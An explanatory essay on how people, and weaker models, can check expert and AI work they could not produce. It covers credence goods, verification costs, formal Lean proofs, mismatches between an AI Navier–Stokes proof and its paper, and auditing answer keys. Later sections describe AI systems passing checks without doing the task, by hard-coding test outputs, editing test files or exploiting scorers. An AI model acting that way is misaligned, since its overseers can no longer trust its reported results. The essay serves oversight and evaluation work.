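# Checking the work of experts and AI systems that know more than the checker

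## How people judge work they could not do themselves

Investors, journal editors, judges and managers regularly decide whether to accept work that they could not have produced. They compare it with a known answer, score it against a list of criteria, examine a sample closely, pay a second expert, let an opponent attack it, or wait to see what happens. The same problem now arises with AI systems, which write software, legal drafts and statistical analyses faster than their users can read them and, in some fields, better than their users could write them. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the study of how people, or weaker models, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Supervising unreliable experts*, by the blogger yondonfu, points out that organisations have always relied on fallible experts and on supervisors who know less than those experts do.

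### Three supervisors

A venture capital partner deciding whether to invest in a start-up with a new battery chemistry, and at what price, is usually not a chemist. The partner relies on the founders' account and track record, the start-up's own test data, the opinions of a few outside chemists, and what potential customers say. The partner can also invest in stages, so that an early mistake loses less money. The result takes years to arrive and is hard to interpret even then, because a start-up with sound chemistry can fail when nobody wants the battery.

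An editor deciding whether to publish a specialist manuscript, send it back for revision or reject it may know only a neighbouring field. The editor relies on the manuscript, sometimes the data and code, and reports from referees who read closely but rarely repeat the work. This process can catch serious errors. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, newspapers around the world reported a triumph, but according to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, a reviewer then found a significant flaw that took Wiles another year to repair. An editor can handle such a paper without following the proof, but must find referees who can follow it and recognise a serious objection when they raise one.

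When an expert testifies that a chemical caused a plaintiff's illness, the judge decides only whether to admit the testimony and, if there is no jury, how much weight to give it. The judge can apply legal tests to the expert's method and consider the expert's report, qualifications, and answers under cross-examination, often along with testimony from an opposing expert. The judge has to rule even when the testimony is hard to assess, whereas a venture partner can pass on a puzzling firm and wait for an easier one.

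These people rely on evidence about the person who did the work, the method, and how other experts react to the work, rather than repeating it themselves. They also have some leverage over the expert, since the partner can refuse further money, a journal can retract a paper, and a witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury.

The checker is the person, group or program that decides whether to accept a piece of work. A checker can accept wrong work (a false acceptance) or reject sound work (a false rejection). The share of wrong work that a check detects is its catch rate, which medical statisticians call sensitivity. Checkers do not discover the two errors equally often, and their chance of discovering a false rejection depends on the kind of work. An investor who turns down a good firm may later see it succeed with someone else's money, but a judge who excludes a sound expert will usually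 never learn of the mistake.

### Credence goods

Economists have studied the same difficulty in car repair and medicine. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. The literature uses the term in two slightly different ways. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) treats the key feature as buyers not knowing what they need. A driver, for example, can see that the car runs again but cannot tell whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) notes that other economists apply the term to things like organic food, where buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it. An AI-written data analysis can be a credence good in both senses, because the manager who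 orders it may not know which method the question requires and may be unable to tell afterwards whether the answer was right.

A dishonest expert can cheat such a buyer by doing too little (undertreatment), doing more than the problem requires (overtreatment), or billing for work that never happened (overcharging). Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the form of cheating depends on what the buyer can check. Suppose a customer pays only if the car runs, but cannot see what the mechanic did. If the car needs only a minor repair, a dishonest mechanic will do that and bill for a major one, since actually doing the major repair would cost more and bring in the same money. If the customer also asks for the replaced part, the mechanic can no longer bill for an imaginary repair, but he can still profit by replacing a part that was fine. A partial check moves the cheating to whatever the check does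 not cover. Institutional safeguards also tend to be partial. Warranties deal with undertreatment, for example, and separating doctors from pharmacies deals with overtreatment.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a small market game from the earlier experiments in which the damage is easy to compute. A consumer has a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and a solution is worth 10. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only the small problem. The expensive treatment costs 6 and solves both. A consumer who stays away keeps 1.6. If experts always gave the right treatment, the average cost would be 4 and each visit would create a gain of 6. But a selfish expert under no constraint always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of the two posted prices, *p*. The consumer then expects 0.5 × (10 − *p*) − 0.5 × *p*, which is 5 − *p*,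 and will come only if that is at least 1.6. Prices are whole numbers, so *p* can be at most 3, and competition pushes it down to 3. The consumer ends up with 2 on average and the expert with 1, so half of the possible gain is lost even though the consumer foresaw how the expert would behave.

Dulleck and colleagues tested four possible remedies for such a market on 936 participants, in every combination. Under liability, sellers had to solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, buyers could see which treatment they had received, so sellers had to charge for the one they had really given. Reputation meant that buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition meant that they could choose among sellers. Theory predicted that liability or verifiability alone would be enough, but in the laboratory liability mattered a great deal and verifiability hardly at all.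 Reputation had little influence, though the experiment was a limited test of it because buyers knew only their own history with a seller and could not hear from other customers. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient as long as sellers could get away with insufficient work.

### Can a non-expert supervise at all?

Some people doubt that a non-expert can tell which expert work is bad. The best-known version of this doubt comes from a debate about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Some researchers hope to hand much of the alignment work to AI systems. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as johnswentworth, argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that this would put people in the position of the client in a comedy sketch called "The Expert". The client asks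 for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client doesn't know enough to understand why.

Wentworth builds a serious argument on the sketch. An ignorant client may hire the wrong expert. In an example he borrows from the essayist Paul Graham, people without taste cannot recognise a good designer from a portfolio, and awards are little help because fashion and connections drive them. Even if the client finds a competent expert, each may wrongly believe that they have understood the other. The most damaging problem is that a client who cannot see that anything went wrong cannot recover by fixing it, as people normally do. Wentworth concludes that the client's own understanding is the main bottleneck, and that making the expert cleverer does little to help.

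Jonathan Paulson, in the top-rated comment under the post, replied that this proves far too much, because most white-collar work is outsourced thinking and it is frequently easier to be confident that work is right than to do it. Others have made the same point independently. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that finding a bug in a large code base is hard, but deciding whether it really is a bug is much easier once somebody has pointed to it. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check.

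Wentworth answered that in most successful outsourcing, the client could have done the work, the work only has to look good to outsiders, or the product is standard, like a simple will. Paulson countered that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone and that nobody at Boeing could design a whole aeroplane. Wentworth replied that the leader only needs to be capable of each individual piece, that Steve Jobs probably was, and that Boeing's planes are probably far from optimal. This is the weakest part of his case. He says himself that the claim about Jobs is a guess, and if any success by a non-expert can count as "suboptimal", it is hard to see what would refute his rule.

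A commenter called DirectedEvolution asked when outsourcing works, and answered that a non-expert can commission something if the result is easy to evaluate, the non-expert can offer a credible reward, and somebody is able to achieve it. President Kennedy did not need to understand rocket science to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come back. Louis XV could have paid any sum for a smallpox vaccine, but nobody in his time had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. Wentworth largely agreed and added the case of an uncle in the septic tank business who commissioned an app for keeping track of customers. The uncle can see that the app is slow and full of bugs, but recognising a bad result helps only a buyer who can afford several attempts. He could not tell a competent developer from an incompetent one beforehand, and he cannot afford to keep buying the app until he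 finds a good developer.

The two sides ended up closer than the post's title suggests. Wentworth had said that failure is the default but not certain, and that people who learn more about a subject can verify more of it. Simon Fischer, another commenter, thought the difficulty lay in alignment itself, where nobody yet knows how to specify or verify a solution. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the post later, argued that checking must be at least somewhat easier than inventing, since otherwise a person who solved alignment could convince nobody of it. She also thought that a reckless laboratory would consult its AI system and then carry out reckless advice. Steven Byrnes observed that if people cannot recognise a good idea, they will not get far by doing the research themselves either.

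The remaining disagreement is about particular kinds of work, and the answer for each depends on how much of what matters is visible to someone who could not have done the work. Wei's essay gives another example, a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which anyone can quickly try out. Trying it out shows whether the pages load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely, which matters more to an attacker. Checkers can also learn more about the work they judge. yondonfu notes that supervisors who sit in on peer reviews and adversarial exercises learn what a good question sounds like without ever becoming experts. This fits Wentworth's advice that clients should learn more about the subject, since even incomplete knowledge helps.

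### Do experts lead experts better?

If knowledge of the work matters this much to a supervisor, organisations led by experts should do better. Amanda Goodall, who has spent much of her career on this claim, examined it in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011). She took the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart surgery) and compared those whose chief executive had trained as a doctor with the rest. The doctor-led hospitals scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality index, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Of the 21 hospitals on the ranking's honour roll, 16 had a physician as chief executive. Bayes Business School's *Putting the experts in charge* describes a similar pattern among basketball coaches who had been top players and Formula 1 team leaders who had been drivers.

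Goodall was careful not to claim that medical leadership caused better performance, because her hospital data cover a single year and the best hospitals may simply attract or prefer doctors as chiefs. Later evidence has been mixed. Mohmad, Lee and Bakit (2024), in *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?*, found eight quantitative studies, all using data from a single point in time. Four found better performance under medical leaders, one under non-medical leaders (it ranked hospitals by their presence on the web), and three found mixed results or no difference. One of the mixed studies, by Kaiser, Schmid and Schlüchtermann (2020), covered 370 German hospitals. Those led by physicians had fewer deaths from pneumonia and more satisfied patients, while those led by managers with business degrees had better finances and better results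 in hip and knee surgery. *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* found a correlation between physician chief executives and patients' recommendations, but it disappeared after adjustment for other variables.

Hospital chief executives do not check diagnoses, and these studies did not measure whether the doctors among them were better at spotting wrong ones. Goodall suggests that expert leaders help through their feel for the core business, their credibility with staff and their ability to attract talent. City, University of London reports a finding closer to everyday supervision. In a sample of 35,000 British and American employees, the strongest predictor of job satisfaction was the immediate boss's competence in the core work, including whether the boss could do the employee's job. But job satisfaction does not show whether employees' work is correct. At most, this research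 makes it plausible that a supervisor's own expertise helps. Much of the effect may come from credibility and morale, which have no obvious counterpart when a machine does the work.

### When the expert is an AI system

An AI system has no licence to lose, no savings from which to pay damages and no career to protect. The firm that sells the system, or the professional who signs off on its output, can carry the liability, but that liability then affects the output only through what they do in response. Erlei ran the market game described above with large language models as the experts. When models also played the consumers and no liability rule applied, no transactions took place, because the expert models set high prices and the consumer models stayed away. Human consumers were less willing to approach a model than a human expert unless liability protected them.

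The same experiments suggest that models have an advantage over human experts, because people can write down a model's objective and show it to the customer. Erlei let human experts delegate to a model, choose its objective and disclose that choice to consumers. Experts who chose a consumer-friendly objective drove out both the selfish models and the experts who did not delegate, and the market became more efficient than one with humans alone. The gain disappeared when consumers could not see the objective. The disclosures in the experiment were true by design, but somebody would have to check a company's statement about its product's objectives.

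A scientist may spend a year on a manuscript that a referee reads in a day or two, so checking adds little to the total time. But an AI model can produce an analysis in minutes that takes a person hours to check properly. When checking takes longer than producing the work, people who are supposed to read everything tend to start skimming.

Copies of one model also share its faults. Ten copies are likely to get the same question wrong in the same way, while ten consultants with different training will make somewhat different mistakes. Because the copies' errors are correlated, agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among people. This also helps the checker somewhat, since a fault found in one analysis is probably present in many others, and the checker then knows what to look for.

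A checker can easily put the same question to a model twenty times, reword it, or slip in altered data to see whether the conclusion changes. A human consultant would not tolerate this for long. If answers to the same question differ, at least some of them are wrong, but if they agree, they may still all be wrong, for the reason just given.

Finally, good writing is no longer a sign of competence. Editors and investors have long used it as a rough filter, which worked because good writers were usually competent in their subject too. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. He thinks AI systems are much better at sounding right than at being right, so a flawed proof looks as convincing as a sound one. This is an expert's impression,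 not a measurement, and models have become far better at mathematics since the 2025 episode that opens the article. Greater accuracy does not restore the filter, though, as long as the wrong answers are as well written as the right ones.

### A thousand analyses a month

Suppose a company's AI system writes 1,000 data analyses a month. Each answers a manager's question, such as whether a price change led customers to cancel, with a figure and a page of explanation. Suppose also that 100 of the analyses reach a wrong conclusion, and that the company pays a reviewer $200 per analysis, who catches 70% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the sound ones.

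| | Sound | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 855 | 30 | 885 |
| Rejected | 45 | 70 | 115 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Review cuts the share of wrong analyses among those in use from 10% to 3.4% (30 out of 885). It costs $200,000 a month, or about $2,860 for each wrong analysis caught. Of the 115 analyses rejected, 45 (39%) are correct.

If the AI system improves until only 10 analyses in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who is as accurate as before catches 7 of the 10 and rejects 5% of the 990 sound ones, or 49.5 on average. About 88% of the 56.5 rejections are therefore mistaken, and each catch now costs more than $28,000. The results are worse because there are far more sound analyses to reject by mistake and far fewer wrong ones to catch.

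In general, if *w* is the share of work that is wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the rate of false rejection, the mistaken share of all rejections is *f*(1 − *w*) / (*f*(1 − *w*) + *cw*). Most rejections are mistaken when *w* is below *f* / (*f* + *c*), which for this reviewer is 0.05 / 0.75, or about 67 wrong analyses in 1,000. Below that level, a manager who looks into a few of the reviewer's objections may well conclude that the reviewer is useless and ignore the 7 real catches along with the 49 or 50 false alarms.

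The manager never sees the table, only the totals, which in the first case are 885 acceptances and 115 rejections. A reviewer who rejected 115 analyses at random, without opening them, would report the same totals. That reviewer would catch 11 or 12 of the 100 wrong analyses, so 10% of the accepted work would be wrong, just as if nobody had checked. To tell the two reviewers apart, the company needs to know their catch rates, and to measure those, somebody has to give them analyses whose faults are already known.

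## Checking against an answer key, a test or a formal proof

A sudoku is quick to check because its rules settle in advance what counts as a solution. When a checker has a standard like that, it doesn't matter how the expert reached the answer or whether the expert is honest. The simplest standard is a known correct answer, called an answer key, or a test that stands in for one. A program can often compare the work against it for far less than the $200 per analysis that the company in the running example pays its reviewer.

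### Why checking can cost less than the work

Matrix multiplication is a good example because simple arithmetic shows both how much work a check saves and how likely it is to miss an error. A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, or a billion when *n* is 1,000. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product without repeating all that work.

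Suppose an expert claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, all *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. The checker draws a column *r* of random zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the resulting column with *C* times *r*. If the claim is true, the two columns are equal, so the test never rejects a correct product, though computers that round their numbers need a small tolerance. Each of the three products multiplies a table by one column, which takes only *n*² multiplications.

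Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The expert hands in (19, 22) and (43, 51), with one wrong number. The checker draws one of four equally likely columns.

| Random column *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
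| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

One round therefore misses this error half the time, and no error in a table of any size does better than that. To see why, pick a wrong entry and suppose the checker has drawn every number in *r* except the one that multiplies it. Changing that last number from 0 to 1 shifts the difference between the two sides by exactly the size of the error, so at most one of the two choices can make the sides agree. Twenty independent rounds all miss the error with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For tables with 1,000 rows, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the billion needed to redo the work. (For a 2×2 table it would be quicker to redo it.)

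The guarantee has two conditions, which also apply to less exact answer keys. First, the expert must not know the random column in advance. An expert who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could fill the second column of the answer with anything. Second, the test confirms only that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, so a correct multiplication passes every round even if somebody entered last year's sales figures as *A* by mistake.

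### What a pass guarantees

The strongest check is a formal proof, in which the author writes both the statement and its proof as code in a language such as Lean. A small core program, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results already proved. A pass means that the statement, exactly as written in the code, follows from the axioms.

The kernel could contain a bug. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook says this is very unlikely for an established system, and that a false result would get through only if its faulty proof happened to exploit the bug. That is less reassuring when an AI system tries thousands of proofs until one passes, because with so many attempts it could find one that exploits the bug. Still, Cook is surely right to worry most that people will prove the wrong thing. While doing some work for Amazon's drone programme,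 he looked into formally verified software for avoiding collisions. The software was guaranteed to work if two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, but objects that flew so perfectly would not need it.

A certificate is extra information that makes one particular answer easy to confirm. For example, the factors 83 and 97 let anyone confirm with a single multiplication that 8,051 is not prime. A certificate is as good as a proof for that one answer, but only some kinds of problem have certificates. Cook mentions optimisation, solving equations and finding prime numbers as examples.

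A test suite is a set of inputs for which somebody has written down what a program should do. Passing it shows only that the program behaves correctly on those inputs. If every list in the suite has an odd number of entries, a function for finding the median can pass and still give the wrong answer for lists with an even number.

A checker learns even less from a known answer, because an expert can reach the right answer by a lucky guess or a wrong method. Known answers also exist only for questions that somebody has already settled, so a checker can use them to measure how often a system is right on old questions, but not to confirm its answer to a new one.

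Consistency checks are the weakest of these methods. An accountant checks that the money going into a transaction equals the money coming out, and an engineer checks that a simulation conserves energy. Cook calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. A failure proves that something is wrong, but work that passes can still contain many kinds of error.

The stronger methods cover only parts of the work at the company with 1,000 analyses a month. A formal proof cannot show that a price change led customers to cancel, because that depends on what customers did and which of them make a fair comparison. But a program can rerun each analysis on a fresh copy of the data and confirm that the customers who left and those who stayed add up to the total. The company can also test whether the AI system finds the right answer in invented data, such as a set in which a price rise adds exactly 3 cancellations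 per 100 customers. Suppose these automatic checks catch 40 of the 100 wrong analyses, mostly ones with coding mistakes, and reject no sound ones. That leaves 960 analyses, of which 60 (6.25%) are wrong. Most of those 60 use correct code to carry out an unsuitable method.

### OpenAI's mathematics in 2026

Mathematics should be the easiest field for checking an AI system, because a formal proof can settle whether a theorem is true. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. An internal model found the arguments, using computing that would have cost customers about $2,000 in total. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

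On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with some quantity such as velocity growing without limit in a finite time, and there was a $1 million prize for the answer. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI said that a model well beyond its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had proved that this can happen. Mint reported that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, so the machine check took about a fifth as long as the discovery.

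Then, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results, chosen from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. This time most of the work had no formal proof. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, Infobae reported, citing OpenAI's repository. The mathematician Melissa Lee, writing in Information Age (2026), gave the number with a formal proof as 300, which is consistent with 42% if each manuscript has one main result. She added that some of the formalisations are incorrect.

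OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the two others had taken from it. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an outdated citation, so some of the faults were serious and others trivial. The reports disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, but the earlier Infobae report, drawing on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts, which would mean that the company's own checks had missed an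 elementary mistake.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but they reflect only what people noticed in the first few days, so the true share of faulty manuscripts could be much higher. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worried most about the proofs without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field, number theory. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. A specialist may find far less machine-checked work in one field than the overall share suggests. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought that OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

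Townsend was not surprised that one error had spread to several manuscripts. When hundreds of papers build on one another, it makes sense to first check the ones that most of the others rely on.

Without formal proofs, checkers lose their usual advantage, because checking a result can take much longer than producing it. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Lee points out that reviewers can take years over a long technical paper. One of her senior colleagues tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and could not make sense of it. He told her that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

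### A correct proof of a different argument

The Navier–Stokes result came with a formal proof in Lean and a long paper for human readers. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that Lean had not checked the argument in the long paper. They object to certifying a text by autoformalisation, the use of an AI system to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language.

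Their smallest example, which needs only school algebra, is to prove that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A user gives a chatbot the argument that the polynomial factors as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative in this range, so their product is too. The factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 while *p* is 1. The sign claim is also wrong, because *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), where the square can't be negative and the other factor isn't negative in this range.

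The user asked the chatbot, running a version of GPT-6 Astra, to write the argument as a Lean proof that would pass. The chatbot found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof of the theorem, which is true, and Lean accepted it. But anyone who then saw the original argument labelled "verified in Lean" would believe its false factorisation.

Bastounis and colleagues explain how this happens. The system starts with a formal version of the theorem and a written proof. It drafts a formal proof and revises until Lean accepts one. Nothing in this loop tests whether the formal proof still follows the written one. If the written argument is wrong, a faithful translation will never pass, so the loop can end only when the system finds a different argument. In a second example, the written proof was correct, but the chatbot left out the proof's main step, a change of coordinates, and proved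 the same theorem without it.

They found two such mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One concerns an auxiliary estimate of how smooth the solution of an equation is, given how smooth the input is. In the paper, controlling some number of derivatives of the solution requires controlling four more derivatives of the input. The Lean version requires five more, so it is weaker. The other mismatch concerns a bound involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean bound is proved differently and depends on an additional quantity, a measure of how steeply the velocity difference between two solutions varies. A reader cannot derive the paper's bound from the Lean bound using the relations given in the paper.

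GPT-6 Astra pointed out each of these discrepancies after about three minutes, when given the passage and asked whether the translation was faithful. Confirming them by hand was slow and delicate. The two examples give little indication of how many mismatches there are, and nobody has shown that either of the written estimates is false. Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct.

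Lean certifies the final statement in the code, with its terms defined as the code defines them. A person who reads that statement and agrees that it expresses the Navier–Stokes question has very good reason to believe the answer. Lean does not certify the written argument or its intermediate results, such as the four-derivative estimate, so a mathematician who wants to use that estimate elsewhere must check it separately. Hansen himself thinks that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

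Whether the mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants from the proof. An engineer who needs only the theorem loses nothing. Mathematicians usually also want the method, which they hope to use on other problems, so a wrong written proof harms them even if the theorem is true.

Definitions can go wrong in the same way as proofs, and then even the theorem is in doubt. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, counting 0 as natural. No such number exists, since every number is itself plus 0. But Lean's standard operation for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this operation sets *n* to 0 without a warning, and Lean will then accept results about a number that the textbook failed to define.

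Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can recognise every case in which a definition fails like this. The problem is even harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing showed no program can answer in every case. Their result rules out a translator that is right about every possible text. This limit matters less in practice, because a checker needs to understand only one particular statement, and people regularly establish that a particular program will stop.

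In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. AI systems did most of the checking that the code matched the books. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but when the Lean user Jack McCarthy went through them, he could not find one without a fatal error. Another user found that in algebraic geometry the project had proved only what Lean's public library already contained. Lean experts caught these failures quickly, but nobody is going to read all 13 million lines of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem. With a proof that long, people have to concentrate on the final statement and its definitions, which are much shorter.

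Sometimes outsiders have no proof to examine. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

### Checking the written argument in pieces

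A checker who cares about the written argument needs a method that examines the text itself. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between Lean and an ordinary reading. An AI model rewrites a proof as a series of short modules in plain language, each with its assumptions, conclusion and justification. The model then checks one module at a time, assuming the earlier results that module relies on are correct. A last step collects the objections and separates those that matter from those that don't.

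Splitting a proof into parts makes some errors easier to see. In one attempt at a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an early lemma established that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step used the lemma as if it had shown that all nonzero members of the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma but has mixed signs. Someone reading a long proof may remember the lemma only roughly. The module-by-module check had the lemma's exact wording beside the later step and rejected that step.

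Barkallah and colleagues compared this procedure with simply asking a model to find the errors in the original text. They tested both methods on 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems, 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed, and answers to First Proof, a research-level challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that answers to this challenge are hard to judge without expert review. When the same share of each method's objections was justified, the modular procedure found more of the real errors on all three sets. On the competition proofs, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, and the gain was mainly fewer false alarms. On the research papers, which are longer and harder, the modular procedure found clearly more errors.

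A pass is still much weaker evidence than a pass in Lean, because a language model replaces the kernel and can overlook a gap. The rewriting can also change the argument, so the procedure includes an optional step in which a model compares the new version with the original and repairs differences. A model that is good at producing proofs may also be bad at checking them. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, was only 50% accurate when grading Olympiad proofs.

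Running the procedure several times and rejecting a proof if any run reports an error catches more flawed proofs, but it also rejects more sound ones. If each run wrongly rejected 5% of sound proofs, and the runs were independent, eight runs would reject about 34% of them. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual increases in false rejections and in errors caught would probably both be smaller.

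### How keys fail

Even when checking an answer only means comparing two numbers, the answer key can be wrong. The research institute Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Experts had carefully written and reviewed these problems, so a company that writes its own key in an afternoon should expect mistakes too.

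Software tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming tasks, each with tests for the finished code. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, even if all the unaudited tasks were fine. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It recommended moving to a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, which it later had to audit too.

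Errors in an answer key do more harm as the system improves. Suppose the company has a key for all 1,000 of its analyses, and 5% of the key's answers are wrong. If 10 of the analyses are wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, checking against the key will reject about 50 sound analyses and about 10 wrong ones. About five in six rejections will be mistaken, and a manager who trusts the key will conclude that the system is wrong about 6% of the time, when the real figure is 1%.

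An answer key can also be correct but cover too little. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers then assessed a sample of the code as the projects' maintainers would, and found none that they could have added to the projects without changes, because it lacked tests or documentation or was poorly written. Newer models may well write tidier code, but the tests still wouldn't distinguish it from untidy code, because nobody designed them to.

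The hardest failure to deal with is a system that passes the check without doing the task. A program can pass a test by recognising the test's input and returning the expected output, or by changing the file that contains the tests. This can happen without any intention to deceive if somebody rewards the system for passing or lets it retry until it passes, as in the loop that turned a wrong factorisation into a valid proof.

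There is no obvious way to count attempts that exploit the scoring. METR usually reports a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how it treated these attempts, and it did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a system solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, exploits the scorer on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if the exploits count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 62.5% (50 out of 80) if they are left out. Counting them as successes gives the system credit for cheating, but counting them as failures treats it as unable to do those 20 tasks, although it might have solved some of them honestly.

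### Auditing a key before relying on it

Auditing the key takes time only once, but a faulty key makes every verdict that relies on it unreliable. The steps below apply to answer keys, test suites and formal proofs, except where they mention Lean.

1. Write down in ordinary words what a pass is supposed to establish, and only then read the key. With a Lean proof, read the final theorem and every definition it uses, and look for cases in which an undefined quantity silently receives a default value. Someone who knows the subject but did not write the code should do this. An AI translation back into English can help that person find the way around, but it may contain mistakes of its own.

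2. If the written explanation matters, check it separately. Choose the steps that later work will rely on, find the corresponding results in the formal proof, and compare their assumptions and conclusions word for word. Asking a model to list discrepancies is cheap, as the Navier–Stokes case showed, but a person has to confirm them.

3. Run the check again on a machine that the producer of the work does not control. For Lean, this means compiling the code from a clean copy and listing the axioms on which the final theorem depends. The proof should contain no added axioms and no use of "sorry", the keyword with which an author tells Lean to accept a step without proof. It is also worth looking for commands that bypass the kernel and trust the compiler instead.

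4. Give the key work that is known to be correct, including solutions that reach the goal by an unusual route. If it rejects any of them, it is testing for one particular solution and not for a correct one.

5. Then give it work that should fail, such as an empty file, a program that always returns the same number, and an analysis with one changed figure. A key that accepts an empty file has a fault that a capable system will sooner or later find.

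6. Have an expert examine cases in which a strong system disagrees with the key, since wrong answers in the key will collect there. OpenAI found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by looking at tasks that models often failed. Look at some passes too, because a test that is too easy never causes a disagreement.

7. Keep the answers and the tests where the system can neither read nor change them, and replace items that may have reached its training data. For the company's analyses this could mean generating new invented data sets every month, with a different true effect in each.

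8. Read the record of how the system reached a sample of its passing answers. If any of them exploited the scorer, report the results with those cases counted both as failures and as successes, and repair the scorer before the next run.

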